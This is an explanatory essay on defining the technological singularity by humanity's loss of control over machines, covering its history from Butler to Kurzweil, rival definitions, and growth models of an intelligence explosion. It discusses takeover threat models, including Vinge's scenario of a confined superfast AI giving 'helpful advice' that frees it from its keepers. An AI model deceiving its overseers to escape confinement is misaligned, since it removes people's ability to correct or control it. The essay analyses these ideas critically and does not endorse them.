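# Defining the technological singularity by loss of collective human control

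## What is the singularity, and how did human control enter the idea?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point in history brought about by machines. One definition places it at the time when humans collectively lose control of the machines they have built. Other definitions describe a break in the pace of technological change, runaway growth in machine intelligence, or a limit beyond which nobody can predict what will happen. The definition by loss of control has no single founder or standard wording, and several writers imply it or rely on it without stating it. The worry behind it is almost a century older than the use of "singularity" for a turning point in technology.

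Superintelligence means a machine intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help design better AI systems, which then contribute more to the next designs. An intelligence explosion occurs if this process greatly accelerates AI progress, but it does not require anything to become infinite. Effective control is the practical power to decide what happens, and in a takeover, AI systems seize it against the will of the people who hold it. Collective human control is the capacity of humanity as a whole, through its institutions, to set, achieve and revise goals for its future, including what its machines do.

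Superintelligence and the loss of human control can occur separately. A superintelligence might, in theory, stay under firm human control. People might also lose control to machines that are not superintelligent, or give it up without any takeover, and the oldest of the founding texts describes something close to that.

### Machines as successors, 1863 to 1951

In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, published a letter in the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* under the pen name Cellarius. The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, applied the theory of evolution to levers, clocks and steam engines. Butler observed that machines were developing much faster than animals and plants, and suggested that usefulness to people acts on machines as natural selection acts on living things. He argued that people were building their own successors as rulers of the earth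 by giving machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves.

Butler described a gradual loss of control rather than a single decisive event. "Day by day", he wrote, the machines gain ground and people become more subservient to them, as more men spend their lives tending or improving machinery. The machines in his letter depend on people for repair and reproduction, and he expected them to treat people about as well as people treat horses and dogs. He thought humanity might even be better off in this domesticated state, so in his account people could lose control without being harmed.

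Butler ends the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed at once. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he writes, the objection proves that "the mischief is already done". The letter is satire, and it is hard to know how much of it he believed, but it implies that a society has lost control of its machines when it can no longer give them up. Later authors speak of a point of no return, after which people can no longer realistically prevent or reverse a loss of control. Butler's version is too strict as a test of who rules. No modern country could give up agriculture either, but few people would conclude that agriculture rules them. Butler gives no argument that depending on machines means being ruled by them.

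Butler returned to the subject in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country that has destroyed its more advanced machinery after a scholar warned that machines would supplant mankind. A later article in the same newspaper traces the novel's ideas back to the letter. The Papers Past archive holds that article under the letter's title, *Darwin Among the Machines*. In the letter, Butler had suggested that it might already be too late to stop, but the people of Erewhon did stop, together and on purpose, so they still had collective control at that point.

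The mathematician Alan Turing had Butler's novel in mind when he took up the question for a BBC radio discussion programme. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) described a faster change than Butler had. He argued that once machines had begun to think, they would soon surpass human powers, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. He concluded that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control", but did not explain how superior intelligence would lead to control. In another broadcast that year, he separated intelligence from control, remarking that even if people kept the machines subservient by switching off the power at strategic moments, they would still feel greatly humbled as a species.

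Historians disagree about how far Turing was joking, and his prediction is also open to interpretation. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about AI, files the passage under a "potentially rapid transition from machine intelligence to machine takeover". That reading is possible, but Turing didn't say how quickly machines would take over, and his words also fit the gradual reversal of roles that Butler had imagined.

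### The word and the explosion, 1958 to 1965

The word "singularity", which neither Butler nor Turing used for any of this, came from Stanislaw Ulam's memoir of his friend and fellow mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it was making in human life. He wrote that both seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could not go on living as they had before.

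A lot of later writing relies on this one sentence. It is Ulam's summary of a conversation, not a quotation from von Neumann, and it appears in a passage about von Neumann's talk and temperament. The sentence doesn't mention thinking machines or control, and the familiar form of human affairs could end while people remained fully in charge of what replaced it.

The mathematical meaning of "essential singularity" gives a little more evidence of what Ulam meant. In complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers, a pole is a point near which a function grows towards infinity. Near an essential singularity, the function instead comes arbitrarily close to every possible value within any neighbourhood of the point, however small. The popular image of a curve rising to infinity therefore fits a pole better than it fits Ulam's term. On the next page of the memoir, Ulam remarked that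 von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it is already known, but it cannot extend the function to an essential singularity. Ulam did not connect the two remarks, and he may have intended only a figure of speech. If he did intend the technical sense, the original idea was closer to a limit on forecasting than to infinite speed, and far from any claim about who controls the machines.

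The British statistician Irving John Good supplied the mechanism that most later accounts rely on. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Muehlhauser records that Good had already made this argument in 1959. The conclusion goes further than the premises allow, because an explosion also requires that later improvements not become too hard too fast.

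Good introduced human control as a condition when he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The condition applies only to the benefit of needing no further inventions. On his argument, the intelligence explosion happens whether or not the machine is docile. Good therefore saw an explosion under human control as a coherent outcome, and evidently hoped for it. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

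The proviso also requires the machine to be docile before anyone knows how to keep it that way, because people are to learn from the machine itself how to control it. In that sentence, Good does not explain what would make the machine docile in the first place. Even if it did tell people how to control it, they would be following instructions they could not fully check, given by the machine they were supposed to control. Good's phrase leaves open whether that would count as control.

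### Vinge's runaway and its successors

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined Ulam's word with Good's mechanism. In a 1983 piece for the magazine *Omni*, he argued that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition like "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The comparison is about understanding, since nobody can see into the center of a black hole from outside. Ten years later he gave control a prominent place in a fuller account, which he wrote for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored.

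Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, listed several routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might achieve it alone, or large networks might "wake up" together with their users. Interfaces might bind people and computers so closely that the users count as superhuman, and biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He reasoned that greater intelligence would speed up progress, including the creation of still greater intelligences on a shorter time scale. From the human point of view, this would be "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control".

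Vinge's phrase is closer to the definition by loss of control than any other in the founding texts, but he did not use it as his definition. He called superhumanity the essence of the singularity in one place and the "intellectual runaway" its essence in another. Without them, he foresaw a future in which hardware stops improving because people cannot automate the design work. This would be a golden age, but also the end of progress. He expected loss of control to follow from the runaway, and he argued for this at some length because a reader could accept his singularity and still deny that consequence.

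Vinge began with Good's machine, which he thought would not be anyone's tool, any more than human beings are the tools of rabbits. He then argued against a proposal by Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, to confine such machines and examine their results before using them. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year of thought for the prisoners takes about half a minute for the masters. After some years of their own time, the prisoners would surely hit on "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. The alternative was to build rules into the machine's mind, but Vinge argued that rules strict enough to work would make it weaker than machines without them, and that human competition would then favour the dangerous kind.

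The prison story assumes that the machine wants to get out and that its keepers will act on advice they do not understand. The argument about rules is better because it assumes only rivalry among people, which is easier to believe.

Vinge argued that rivalry would keep progress towards superhuman machines going even if every government understood and feared the danger, because each advance in automation brings such an advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. Vinge did not draw this conclusion, but if he was right, humanity as a whole had already lost its say over whether to build these machines, decades before any of them could outthink a person. The loss would come from relations between people, and the machines' intelligence would later make it permanent. Vinge was not completely fatalistic. He said that people are the initiators and can still influence the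 starting conditions, although nobody may know how best to do so.

Vinge was also interested in what he called intelligence amplification, the improvement of human thinking through computers and networks, which he thought a much easier road to superhumanity than AI alone. If some people became superhuman this way, events could run beyond everyone else's control while remaining, in a sense, under human control. Vinge touched only in asides on power going to a few people rather than to machines. He wrote that productive work was becoming the domain of a smaller and more elite fraction of humanity, and that software for group decisions, if people used it in politics, would "simply enforce the power of the persons making the rules".

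The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the merger of people and machines central to the idea of the singularity. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he described a future period in which technological change becomes so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Extrapolating from existing trends, he expected human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, and he repeated both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Since he expected people to merge with the new intelligence, the question of who controls whom matters much less in his account. The irreversibility he stressed does not imply a loss of human control, because people can deliberately choose an irreversible change, as governments did when they eradicated smallpox.

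Popular reference writing has since made loss of control part of the definition. One online encyclopedia now opens its article on the singularity by describing a hypothetical event in which "technological growth accelerates beyond human control", causing unpredictable changes in civilization. The article names Good's intelligence explosion as the most popular version of the hypothesis, but Good allowed for an explosion that people keep under control, which would not be a singularity under the encyclopedia's wording. That wording also concerns control over growth, whereas the definition by loss of collective control concerns humanity's control over machines. Either kind of control could be lost without the other, since growth could outrun everyone's plans while each machine still obeyed its owner, and machines could escape human control during a decade of slow growth.

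The meaning of recent statements by people who run AI companies depends on how the singularity is defined. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", and described the transition as part of a single exponential curve without a decisive tipping point. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun that year. If these statements are about the pace of change, someone could check them against a growth curve. If the singularity is defined as the loss of collective control, they would mean that humanity no longer decides what its machines do, and nothing in Altman's description of a smooth curve suggests that he meant that.

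## Do the competing definitions pick out the same event?

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected Altman's claim that the singularity had begun and added that nobody knows what the word means. The writers who have sorted the definitions most carefully give reasons to doubt that they all pick out the same event. If they did, as "the morning star" and "the evening star" both pick out Venus, the confusion would do little harm, because people could still agree on whether the event had happened.

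### How writers have sorted the definitions

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer and researcher on AI, divided discussions of the singularity into three schools, each with a core claim and a bolder strong claim. The accelerating-change school holds that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. The event-horizon school holds that minds better than human ones would make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because only an equally intelligent mind could predict what a superhuman one will do. The intelligence-explosion school starts from Good's argument about machines that design better machines, and extends it to people with brain-computer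 interfaces. Its strong claim is that, as in a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size.

Yudkowsky's main observation was that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose someone extends Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. The strong event-horizon claim rules out any such description, and the strong explosion claim implies that progress will have left the old curve long before then. People from the three schools could therefore agree that something enormous is coming but disagree about what it would look like.

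Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature. Four describe growth: accelerating change, technology that improves itself, progress that becomes infinite, and an inflexion point at which growth stops speeding up and starts to slow. The others are the intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, a prediction horizon, a phase transition to a new form of organization, and a "complexity disaster", in which growing connections bring the world more benefits but make it less stable until it reaches a crisis. Infinite progress and the inflexion point are close to opposites, since growth that becomes infinite never stops accelerating. Sandberg also noted that a singularity might be local or global and might occur on any timescale from computer time to historical time. He found that writers disagree about whether the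 word refers to a point or a long process.

Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, describe the singularity as "an event or phase" that will radically change human civilization, leaving open which of the two it is. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, takes three features from their work: a quantity, a claim that it will grow at an accelerating rate, and a claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. These features are a template for definitions more than a definition, because each author can choose a different quantity. Computing power, economic output and machine intelligence would all fit, and they need not speed up together.

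The futurist David Wood sets more conditions in *The Singularity Principles*, whose chapter on definitions is also online as Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*. He defines the singularity as a radical discontinuity in human history that is triggered by AIs comprehensively more intelligent than people, lasts a decade at most, and has outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee. He says all four elements matter, so a transformation that took thirty years would not meet his definition, however deep it was.

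Wood describes four other usages. The first is the disruption of a single industry, as when digital photography displaced film. The second is Kurzweil's transformation of all human life, the third is people falling to second place behind superintelligent AIs, and the fourth is Vinge's unknowable future. The third comes close to a definition by loss of control, because in Wood's account human fate would then depend on what AIs do, much as the fate of gorillas now depends on people. He also expects that once superintelligent AI exists, matters will probably be out of human control, but he presents this as a consequence of the singularity and doesn't include it in his four elements. Yudkowsky's and Sandberg's lists have no separate entry for loss of control either.

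### Five criteria and the evidence for each

Most of these meanings reduce to four criteria: accelerating change, discontinuity, superintelligence and a limit of prediction. Loss of control is a fifth. Self-improving technology is a cause of acceleration, and infinite progress is its extreme case. The phase transition and the complexity disaster are both discontinuities between one order and the next. The intelligence explosion produces acceleration and, if it goes far enough, superintelligence. Only the inflexion point fits these criteria badly. Yudkowsky objected that nothing interesting follows from just saying that development is at its fastest.

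To observe accelerating change, someone has to choose a quantity and measure its growth over time. Sandberg discusses a simple model in which knowledge, X, grows at the rate

X′ = gX^φ

where g is a constant and the exponent φ sets how strongly existing knowledge speeds up the search for more. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential. The doubling time stays the same for ever, and no point on the curve differs from any other. If φ is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last and X reaches infinity at a finite date. This is a finite-time singularity. The date depends heavily on φ. For a quantity that starts out growing at 5 per cent a year, the model puts infinity 20 years away if φ is 2, and 200 years away if φ is 1.1.

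Forecasts of this kind have a poor record. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted world population to a curve that reaches infinity, and put the date, Friday 13 November 2026, in the title of their paper. Population stopped following the curve around 1970. Sandberg treats an infinity in a growth model as a sign that the model will stop applying or that some other factor will take over, which seems right. He also describes a dispute over Theodore Modis's list of evolutionary turning points. Modis fitted the data to a curve that levels off, with the present about halfway along. Kurzweil plotted the same data and concluded that the rate of major change doubles every decade. *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)* (Sandberg 2011) recommends looking for feedback loops with increasing returns, and for progress towards minds that are cheap to copy. Both could show that acceleration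 is likely without giving it a date.

A discontinuity would appear as a break between two regimes. The economist Robin Hanson, whose work Sandberg reviews, found that three successive modes of exponential growth fit estimates of world output over the last two million years. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting era, every 909 years in the farming era and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. Each shift took less time than a single doubling in the mode before it. A historian could date such a break afterwards, at least roughly, but by this criterion the shifts to farming and industry would also count as singularities. A break in a growth series is also easier to date than a break in human history, where someone must first decide which features of the old order had to end. Speed does not prove a break, because a takeoff (the transition to superintelligence) can be continuous and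 still become very fast, as the introductory website AISafety.info points out.

Superintelligence looks easier to test, since people can give machines and the best human experts the same tasks. In Sandberg's simplest model, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line, so the lines cross on a single date. In practice, machines pass people at different times on different tasks. *Against The Singularity*, by the critic Tim Tyler, argues that machines will overtake people gradually for this reason, and because people vary so much in ability and jobs vary so much in the ability they require. A panel could still agree on a threshold, such as beating the best people on 95 per cent of a fixed list of tasks, and announce when a machine met it, but a panel with a different list would announce a different date.

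Evidence for a limit of prediction would be forecasts that used to succeed and then began to fail. Sandberg notes that human experts are already weak at long-term forecasting, so a failed forecast about the distant future would show very little. Tyler adds that some things are unpredictable over seconds and others over centuries, and that a prediction horizon moves forward as people approach it. The horizon would have a date only if forecasts collapsed across many subjects at about the same time. The claim of total unpredictability is also too strong. Yudkowsky illustrates the claim with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. A person would have to play at Deep Blue's level to know where it would move, but a weak player who cannot guess a single move can still predict very confidently that it will win.

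Sandberg thinks that long historical series on population, output or inventions can probably neither support nor refute claims about an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. Those claims concern a process that may not have started by the time the data end.

Loss of control raises a different difficulty, because control depends on what people could do, whether or not they do it. The direct evidence would be a failed joint attempt to stop or redirect the machines, so a society that never tried could lose control without noticing. The date of the loss would be the last day on which such an attempt would have succeeded, even if nothing visible happened that day. This makes loss of control the hardest of the five to assign a date to. However, Yudkowsky's complaint about the inflexion point does not apply to it, because loss of control has an important consequence. Humanity can no longer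 correct the mistakes its machines make, or its own mistakes in building them. The definition includes no claim about how the loss would come about.

### Four invented cases

The criteria could differ in meaning and still always be met together. Four invented cases test whether one can be met without another. The entries in the table follow from the case descriptions alone, so "open" means that the description is consistent with the criterion being met or not met.

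| Case | Accelerating change | Discontinuity | Superintelligence | Limit of prediction | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. AI progress runs away for a year, but people can stop it and do | Yes | Doubtful | Open | Brief, and mainly about AI | No |
| B. Machines never improve explosively, but over fifty years they come to run the economy so that nobody can reverse it | No | No sudden break, though a new order by the end | Open | No | Yes |
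| C. Superhuman machines obey the few owners of one firm | Open | Likely | Yes | Partial | Depends on whose control counts |
| D. Change becomes unpredictable without superhuman machines | Open | Open | No | Yes | Open |

In case A, an intelligence explosion takes place and people end it. By the acceleration definition, a singularity began and then stopped, but by the loss-of-control definition none occurred, because people acted together and their machines did what they decided. Wood's definition can't be applied without knowing how intelligent the machines had become before the stop. Whether people could really stop such a process is a separate question about engineering and politics.

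Case B is the reverse, a loss of control without acceleration. Sandberg describes something similar, which he calls a "linear takeover", in which one form of growth outpaces another without accelerating. Suppose that machines make none of an economy's important decisions at the start, and that their share rises by two percentage points every year. They make half of the decisions after 25 years and all of them after 50. At some point people lose the ability to take the decisions back, but the yearly figures don't show when.

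Forecasters could also see case B coming decades ahead, so humanity might lose control of its machines with full warning. Under Wood's ten-year limit, case B would not count as a singularity. Sandberg's list might include it as a slow phase transition, because he allows for singularities on historical timescales.

People might remain necessary to the machines throughout case B. An essay by Elias compares a possible future relation between people and technology to that between gut bacteria and their human host. The host would struggle to survive without the bacteria, but the bacteria do not decide where the host goes. If the comparison holds, data centres that would soon fail without human workers are not necessarily under human control.

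Case C meets the superintelligence criterion even though the machines do not revolt. The owners may know what their machines are trying to achieve even if they cannot follow how, while everyone else may know neither, so the limit of prediction differs between them. Whether control has been lost depends on whether the definition means control by some people or collective control by humanity, which the phrase "human control" leaves unclear. Some people still direct the machines, but humanity as a whole does not unless its institutions can overrule the owners.

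Sandberg reports a model of case D by Kay Hamacher, in which price and quantity in a market adjust to each other in turn. For some supply and demand curves the result is chaotic, so a small uncertainty about the present grows exponentially and soon makes any forecast useless. The model contains no intelligent machines and does not need long-run growth. Unpredictability also does not remove control by itself, because people can often correct a process they cannot foresee, just as a thermostat keeps a room warm without forecasting the weather. People would lose control only if the effects of each correction also became unpredictable, and the description of case D does not specify whether they do.

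Cases A and B matter most here because they show that acceleration and loss of control can each occur without the other. Measuring how fast AI is improving is therefore not enough to determine whether humanity still controls it.

Invented cases show that the definitions differ in meaning, but not how often they would give different results in the real future. Sandberg thought that the different elements would probably, though not necessarily, occur in parallel, and Yudkowsky's core claims lend one another some support. A fast intelligence explosion that nobody managed to stop might satisfy all five criteria within a few years. The choice of definition would hardly matter then, but it matters whenever progress is slower or people keep some power to intervene.

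### Should people stop using the word?

Several critics have concluded that the word "singularity" does more harm than good. In *The Singularity is Nonsense*, Tyler complains that exponential curves have no singular points, and that almost no futurist defends the infinite growth that would justify the name. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate with the journalist George Dvorsky, the novelist Ramez Naam similarly insists that a singularity is a division by zero, and that a very weird future does not qualify. He also thinks the word encourages magical thinking, in which a coming singularity solves poverty, disease and climate change.

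The mismatch with mathematics is a weak reason on its own to object to the term. Physicists still use the word "atom", which once meant "indivisible", even though atoms can be split. However, the mismatch does cause a practical problem. Sandberg observed that some people assume the idea requires a mathematical infinity and dismiss it as physically impossible.

A more serious argument is that the word groups several continuous transitions together as if they were one event. Tyler points out that computers already do much of the work of designing computers, so he expects no moment when machines suddenly take over the task. He predicts that nobody will ever look back and name the date of the singularity. Elias sees no single cause behind the changes he thinks are under way, which include a shift from biological to non-living minds, rising economic inequality and a growing risk of war.

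This argument's claim that there are several transitions is right, at least as a point about meaning, as cases A and B show. But even if the transitions are continuous, they can still cross a threshold. A family that sells its company a few shares at a time can lose control with the sale that takes it below half of the votes, even if no sale is much larger than the others. Control over a machine-run economy has no such rule, so the loss might have no exact date. There could still be years when people clearly had control and later years when they clearly did not.

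Tyler himself would prefer to call the change a "revolution", like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Historians find those names useful even though both transitions were drawn out and have no agreed first day. Continuity is therefore a reason to doubt anyone who claims to know the date of a singularity, but not a good reason to leave the change without a name.

Naam recommends using more specific words than "singularity", and Dvorsky eventually agrees. Dvorsky first defends a narrow sense of the term, as a blind spot in human foresight, but then says it should be retired because it describes what people do not know. According to AISafety.info, researchers working to align AI with human intentions no longer use the word much. The online forum LessWrong still has an entry for it, but mostly takes it to mean the intelligence explosion, which is the term Tyler favours.

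"Intelligence explosion" is a better term than "singularity", but it has also needed dividing. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes an explosion driven by software alone from one that also needs better chip technology, and from one that needs better chip production too. These divisions are useful because each specifies what has to improve. A larger problem is that "intelligence explosion" leaves out case B, a slow and irreversible loss of control. If everyone used it in place of "singularity", people who worry about case B would need another term, such as "point of no return". That would improve careful work, because writers would have to say whether they fear an intelligence explosion or a loss of control.

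Elias also raises an objection that changing the vocabulary would not answer. He doubts that any event, past or future, separates a time when everything was under human control from a time when it wasn't, because he doubts that societies control their own development even now. If he is right, the definition by loss of control has a problem that the other four don't, because people can't lose control they never had.

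## Would an intelligence explosion be a discontinuity, and would it end human control?

Many writers expect an intelligence explosion to end whatever control humanity has today. They claim that machines that improve machines would progress fast enough to cause a sharp break in history, and that people would no longer decide what happens after it. Most of the careful work on the subject concerns the claim about growth rather than the claim about power.

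In September 2026, Alan Chan and colleagues, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published a working paper on automating AI research. According to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the paper defines an intelligence explosion as AI progress, driven by AI itself, that speeds up so much that years of advances happen within months. This definition concerns only how fast progress is compared with its earlier pace. It doesn't require superintelligence or specify who is in charge while the advances happen.

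### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's reasoning into an argument with explicit premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to choose a premise to deny. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

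1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++ before too long. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his timetable is much slower than that of most believers in a singularity.

Chalmers gives two main arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it faster. The second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, and neither is brain simulation,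 since copying a brain more exactly does not make it more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

The explosion comes from the third premise, which relies on the thesis that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. For Chalmers, it would be enough if this proportionality thesis held for a hundred or so steps that together reached superintelligence. He says it could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if more intelligent systems aren't better designers, or if returns diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation and 2.5 per cent in the one after. If the gains kept halving, the total increase would never exceed about 21 per cent.

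Every premise also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers's examples include disasters, disinclination and active prevention. If governments closed every AI laboratory the day after AI+ arrived, his argument would still hold, because prevention is one of the defeaters it excludes. The argument therefore shows at most what happens if nobody stops an explosion, and cannot show that people would be unable to stop one.

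### Thorstad's objections and the replies

*Against the singularity hypothesis* states the hypothesis in a stronger form, in which accelerating growth continues until artificial agents orders of magnitude more intelligent than people are firmly in control of human destiny. This version combines an intelligence explosion with loss of human control, and Thorstad argues against the combination by disputing the claim about growth. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level.

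At 2 per cent growth a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, the same increase would take 20 years. Thorstad treats a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom as typical of the stronger claims. In that model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousandfold increase within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad regards sustained growth of this kind as so unusual that those who predict it need to provide a great deal of evidence, more than a few suggestive considerations.

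Thorstad then argues that good ideas become harder to find, just as the fish left in a pond are the ones that are hard to catch. American regulators approved over forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. The semiconductor industry's research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's Law held only because firms put in more labour and capital. Thorstad applies the same reasoning to Bostrom's assumption that machine intelligence becomes rapidly easier to improve as it rises. According to *Summary*, an online digest of the paper, Thorstad replies that fifty years of better hardware have brought diminishing returns in intelligence, which suggests that improvement has been getting harder.

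These objections are stronger against Bostrom than against Chalmers. Bostrom thinks it highly likely that the transition will take between minutes and years, and his model approaches infinity within 18 months. Chalmers allows decades for each step, and doubling every two years would produce a thousandfold increase in two decades. Such growth would still need evidence, but it doesn't have to accelerate towards infinity.

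Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* treats falling research productivity as a serious problem for forecasts of explosive growth, but it also gives Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's reply that returns to scale can still increase if the returns to producing ideas diminish slowly enough. In semiconductors, each researcher achieved less, but chips kept improving at the old rate because there were many more researchers. If AI systems do the research, each improvement in AI also enlarges the research workforce. The dispute is then a quantitative one about whether the workforce grows fast enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

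### The growth equation

Most models of an intelligence explosion start from a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

This is Sandberg's equation for knowledge with different letters. A is some measure of AI capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k and r replace g and φ. Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 a year. If r is 1, A is about 2.7 after two years. If r is 2, A reaches 2 after one year, 4 after a year and a half, and 20 after 1.9 years, and it has no finite value at year 2. The first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years.

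Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how economists arrive at r. In a standard theory of growth, progress depends on the amount of research labour raised to a power λ, and ideas get harder to find at a rate that a second number, β, describes. If A measures how efficiently software uses computing power, then doubling A lets the same computers do twice as much research. Combining these assumptions, with the amount of computing power held constant, gives

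r = 1 + λ − β

Thorstad's point about the pond is, in effect, that β is greater than zero, but r is still above 1 whenever λ is greater than β.

Chan and colleagues' central estimates, which Li and colleagues use for illustration, are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. These values give an r of 1.39, high enough for an explosion. But the evidence is weak. One estimate of the ratio of λ to β has a 90 per cent range from 0.73 to 2.09, which is consistent with either an explosion or none. Ord also takes λ to be at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ were 1 and β were 1.01, r would be 0.99, too low for an explosion. Reports from AI companies do not settle the matter either. OpenAI measured 3.1 workdays of agent running time for each human workday in August 2026, but Li and colleagues point out that this is not an estimate of any number in the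 equation.

### Why faster loops matter more than bigger steps

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, asked what it takes for a growth curve to reach infinity at a finite date. He replaced kA^r with any function f(A) that gives the speed of progress at each level of capability. The time needed for a small gain is the size of the gain divided by the speed, so the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

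t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

Ord's blow-up condition is that this total is finite. In the example with r = 2, the total is exactly two years. With r = 1, it is infinite, so the curve has no vertical asymptote (a vertical line that a curve approaches but cannot cross).

Growth can also fall between these cases, faster than any exponential but with no asymptote. If the speed of progress equals A times log A, then log A grows exponentially, but A is finite on every date. Ord found that Kurzweil had preferred this form because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. The equation with a fixed power of A cannot represent this kind of growth, so anyone who relies on it will treat all faster-than-exponential growth as reaching infinity in finite time.

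In practice the gap is much wider, because improvements come in steps. An AI system has to design a successor, and people or machines have to train it, before the successor can begin its own research. Ord calls the time each loop takes the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of loops can occur before any given date. Each loop adds a finite amount, so the total is also finite, however large the steps become.

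Ord proves that a singularity in this model requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and A to grow without bound. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a case in 1985 that meets both conditions. Computers double in speed after two years of work by machine researchers, who then work twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings take four years in total. By contrast, if the nth generation takes 1/n of a year, the times add up to infinity and there is no singularity, even if each generation multiplies A by an enormous amount.

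A minimum generation time has a different effect from a minimum doubling time. If no doubling can take less than three months in the example with r = 2, A still reaches 2 after one year, 4 after a year and a half and 8 after a year and three quarters. The next doubling then takes three months instead of six weeks, so A is 16 at year 2 instead of infinite, and it grows exponentially from then on. If instead each generation takes three months but can bring any amount of improvement, A rises more slowly at first and far faster later.

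| Time | r = 1 | r = 2, no limits | r = 2, no doubling under three months | r = 2, one improvement every three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 1.5 years | 2.1 | 4 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 2 years | 2.7 | No finite value | 16 | 5.4 |
| 3 years | 4.5 | None | 256 | About 575 |
| 4 years | 7.4 | None | 4,096 | About 5 × 10³⁰ |

The last column shows that removing the infinity does not make growth slow or safe. It is not a forecast, since some other limit would intervene long before year 4. Ord similarly notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, people would face a decade of progress every year, even if the shape of the curve did not change.

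He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero. Some loops, such as rewriting the software that surrounds a model, take seconds, but they affect only a small part of what makes AI research better. Training a new model takes months, and designing new chip-making technology can take decades. He finds it plausible that growth will begin as an exponential at the pace of human research, speed up as machines shorten the loop, settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off as capability approaches some ceiling. In a model by Li and colleagues, any fixed delay between finding an improvement and putting it to use also prevents growth from reaching infinity in finite time.

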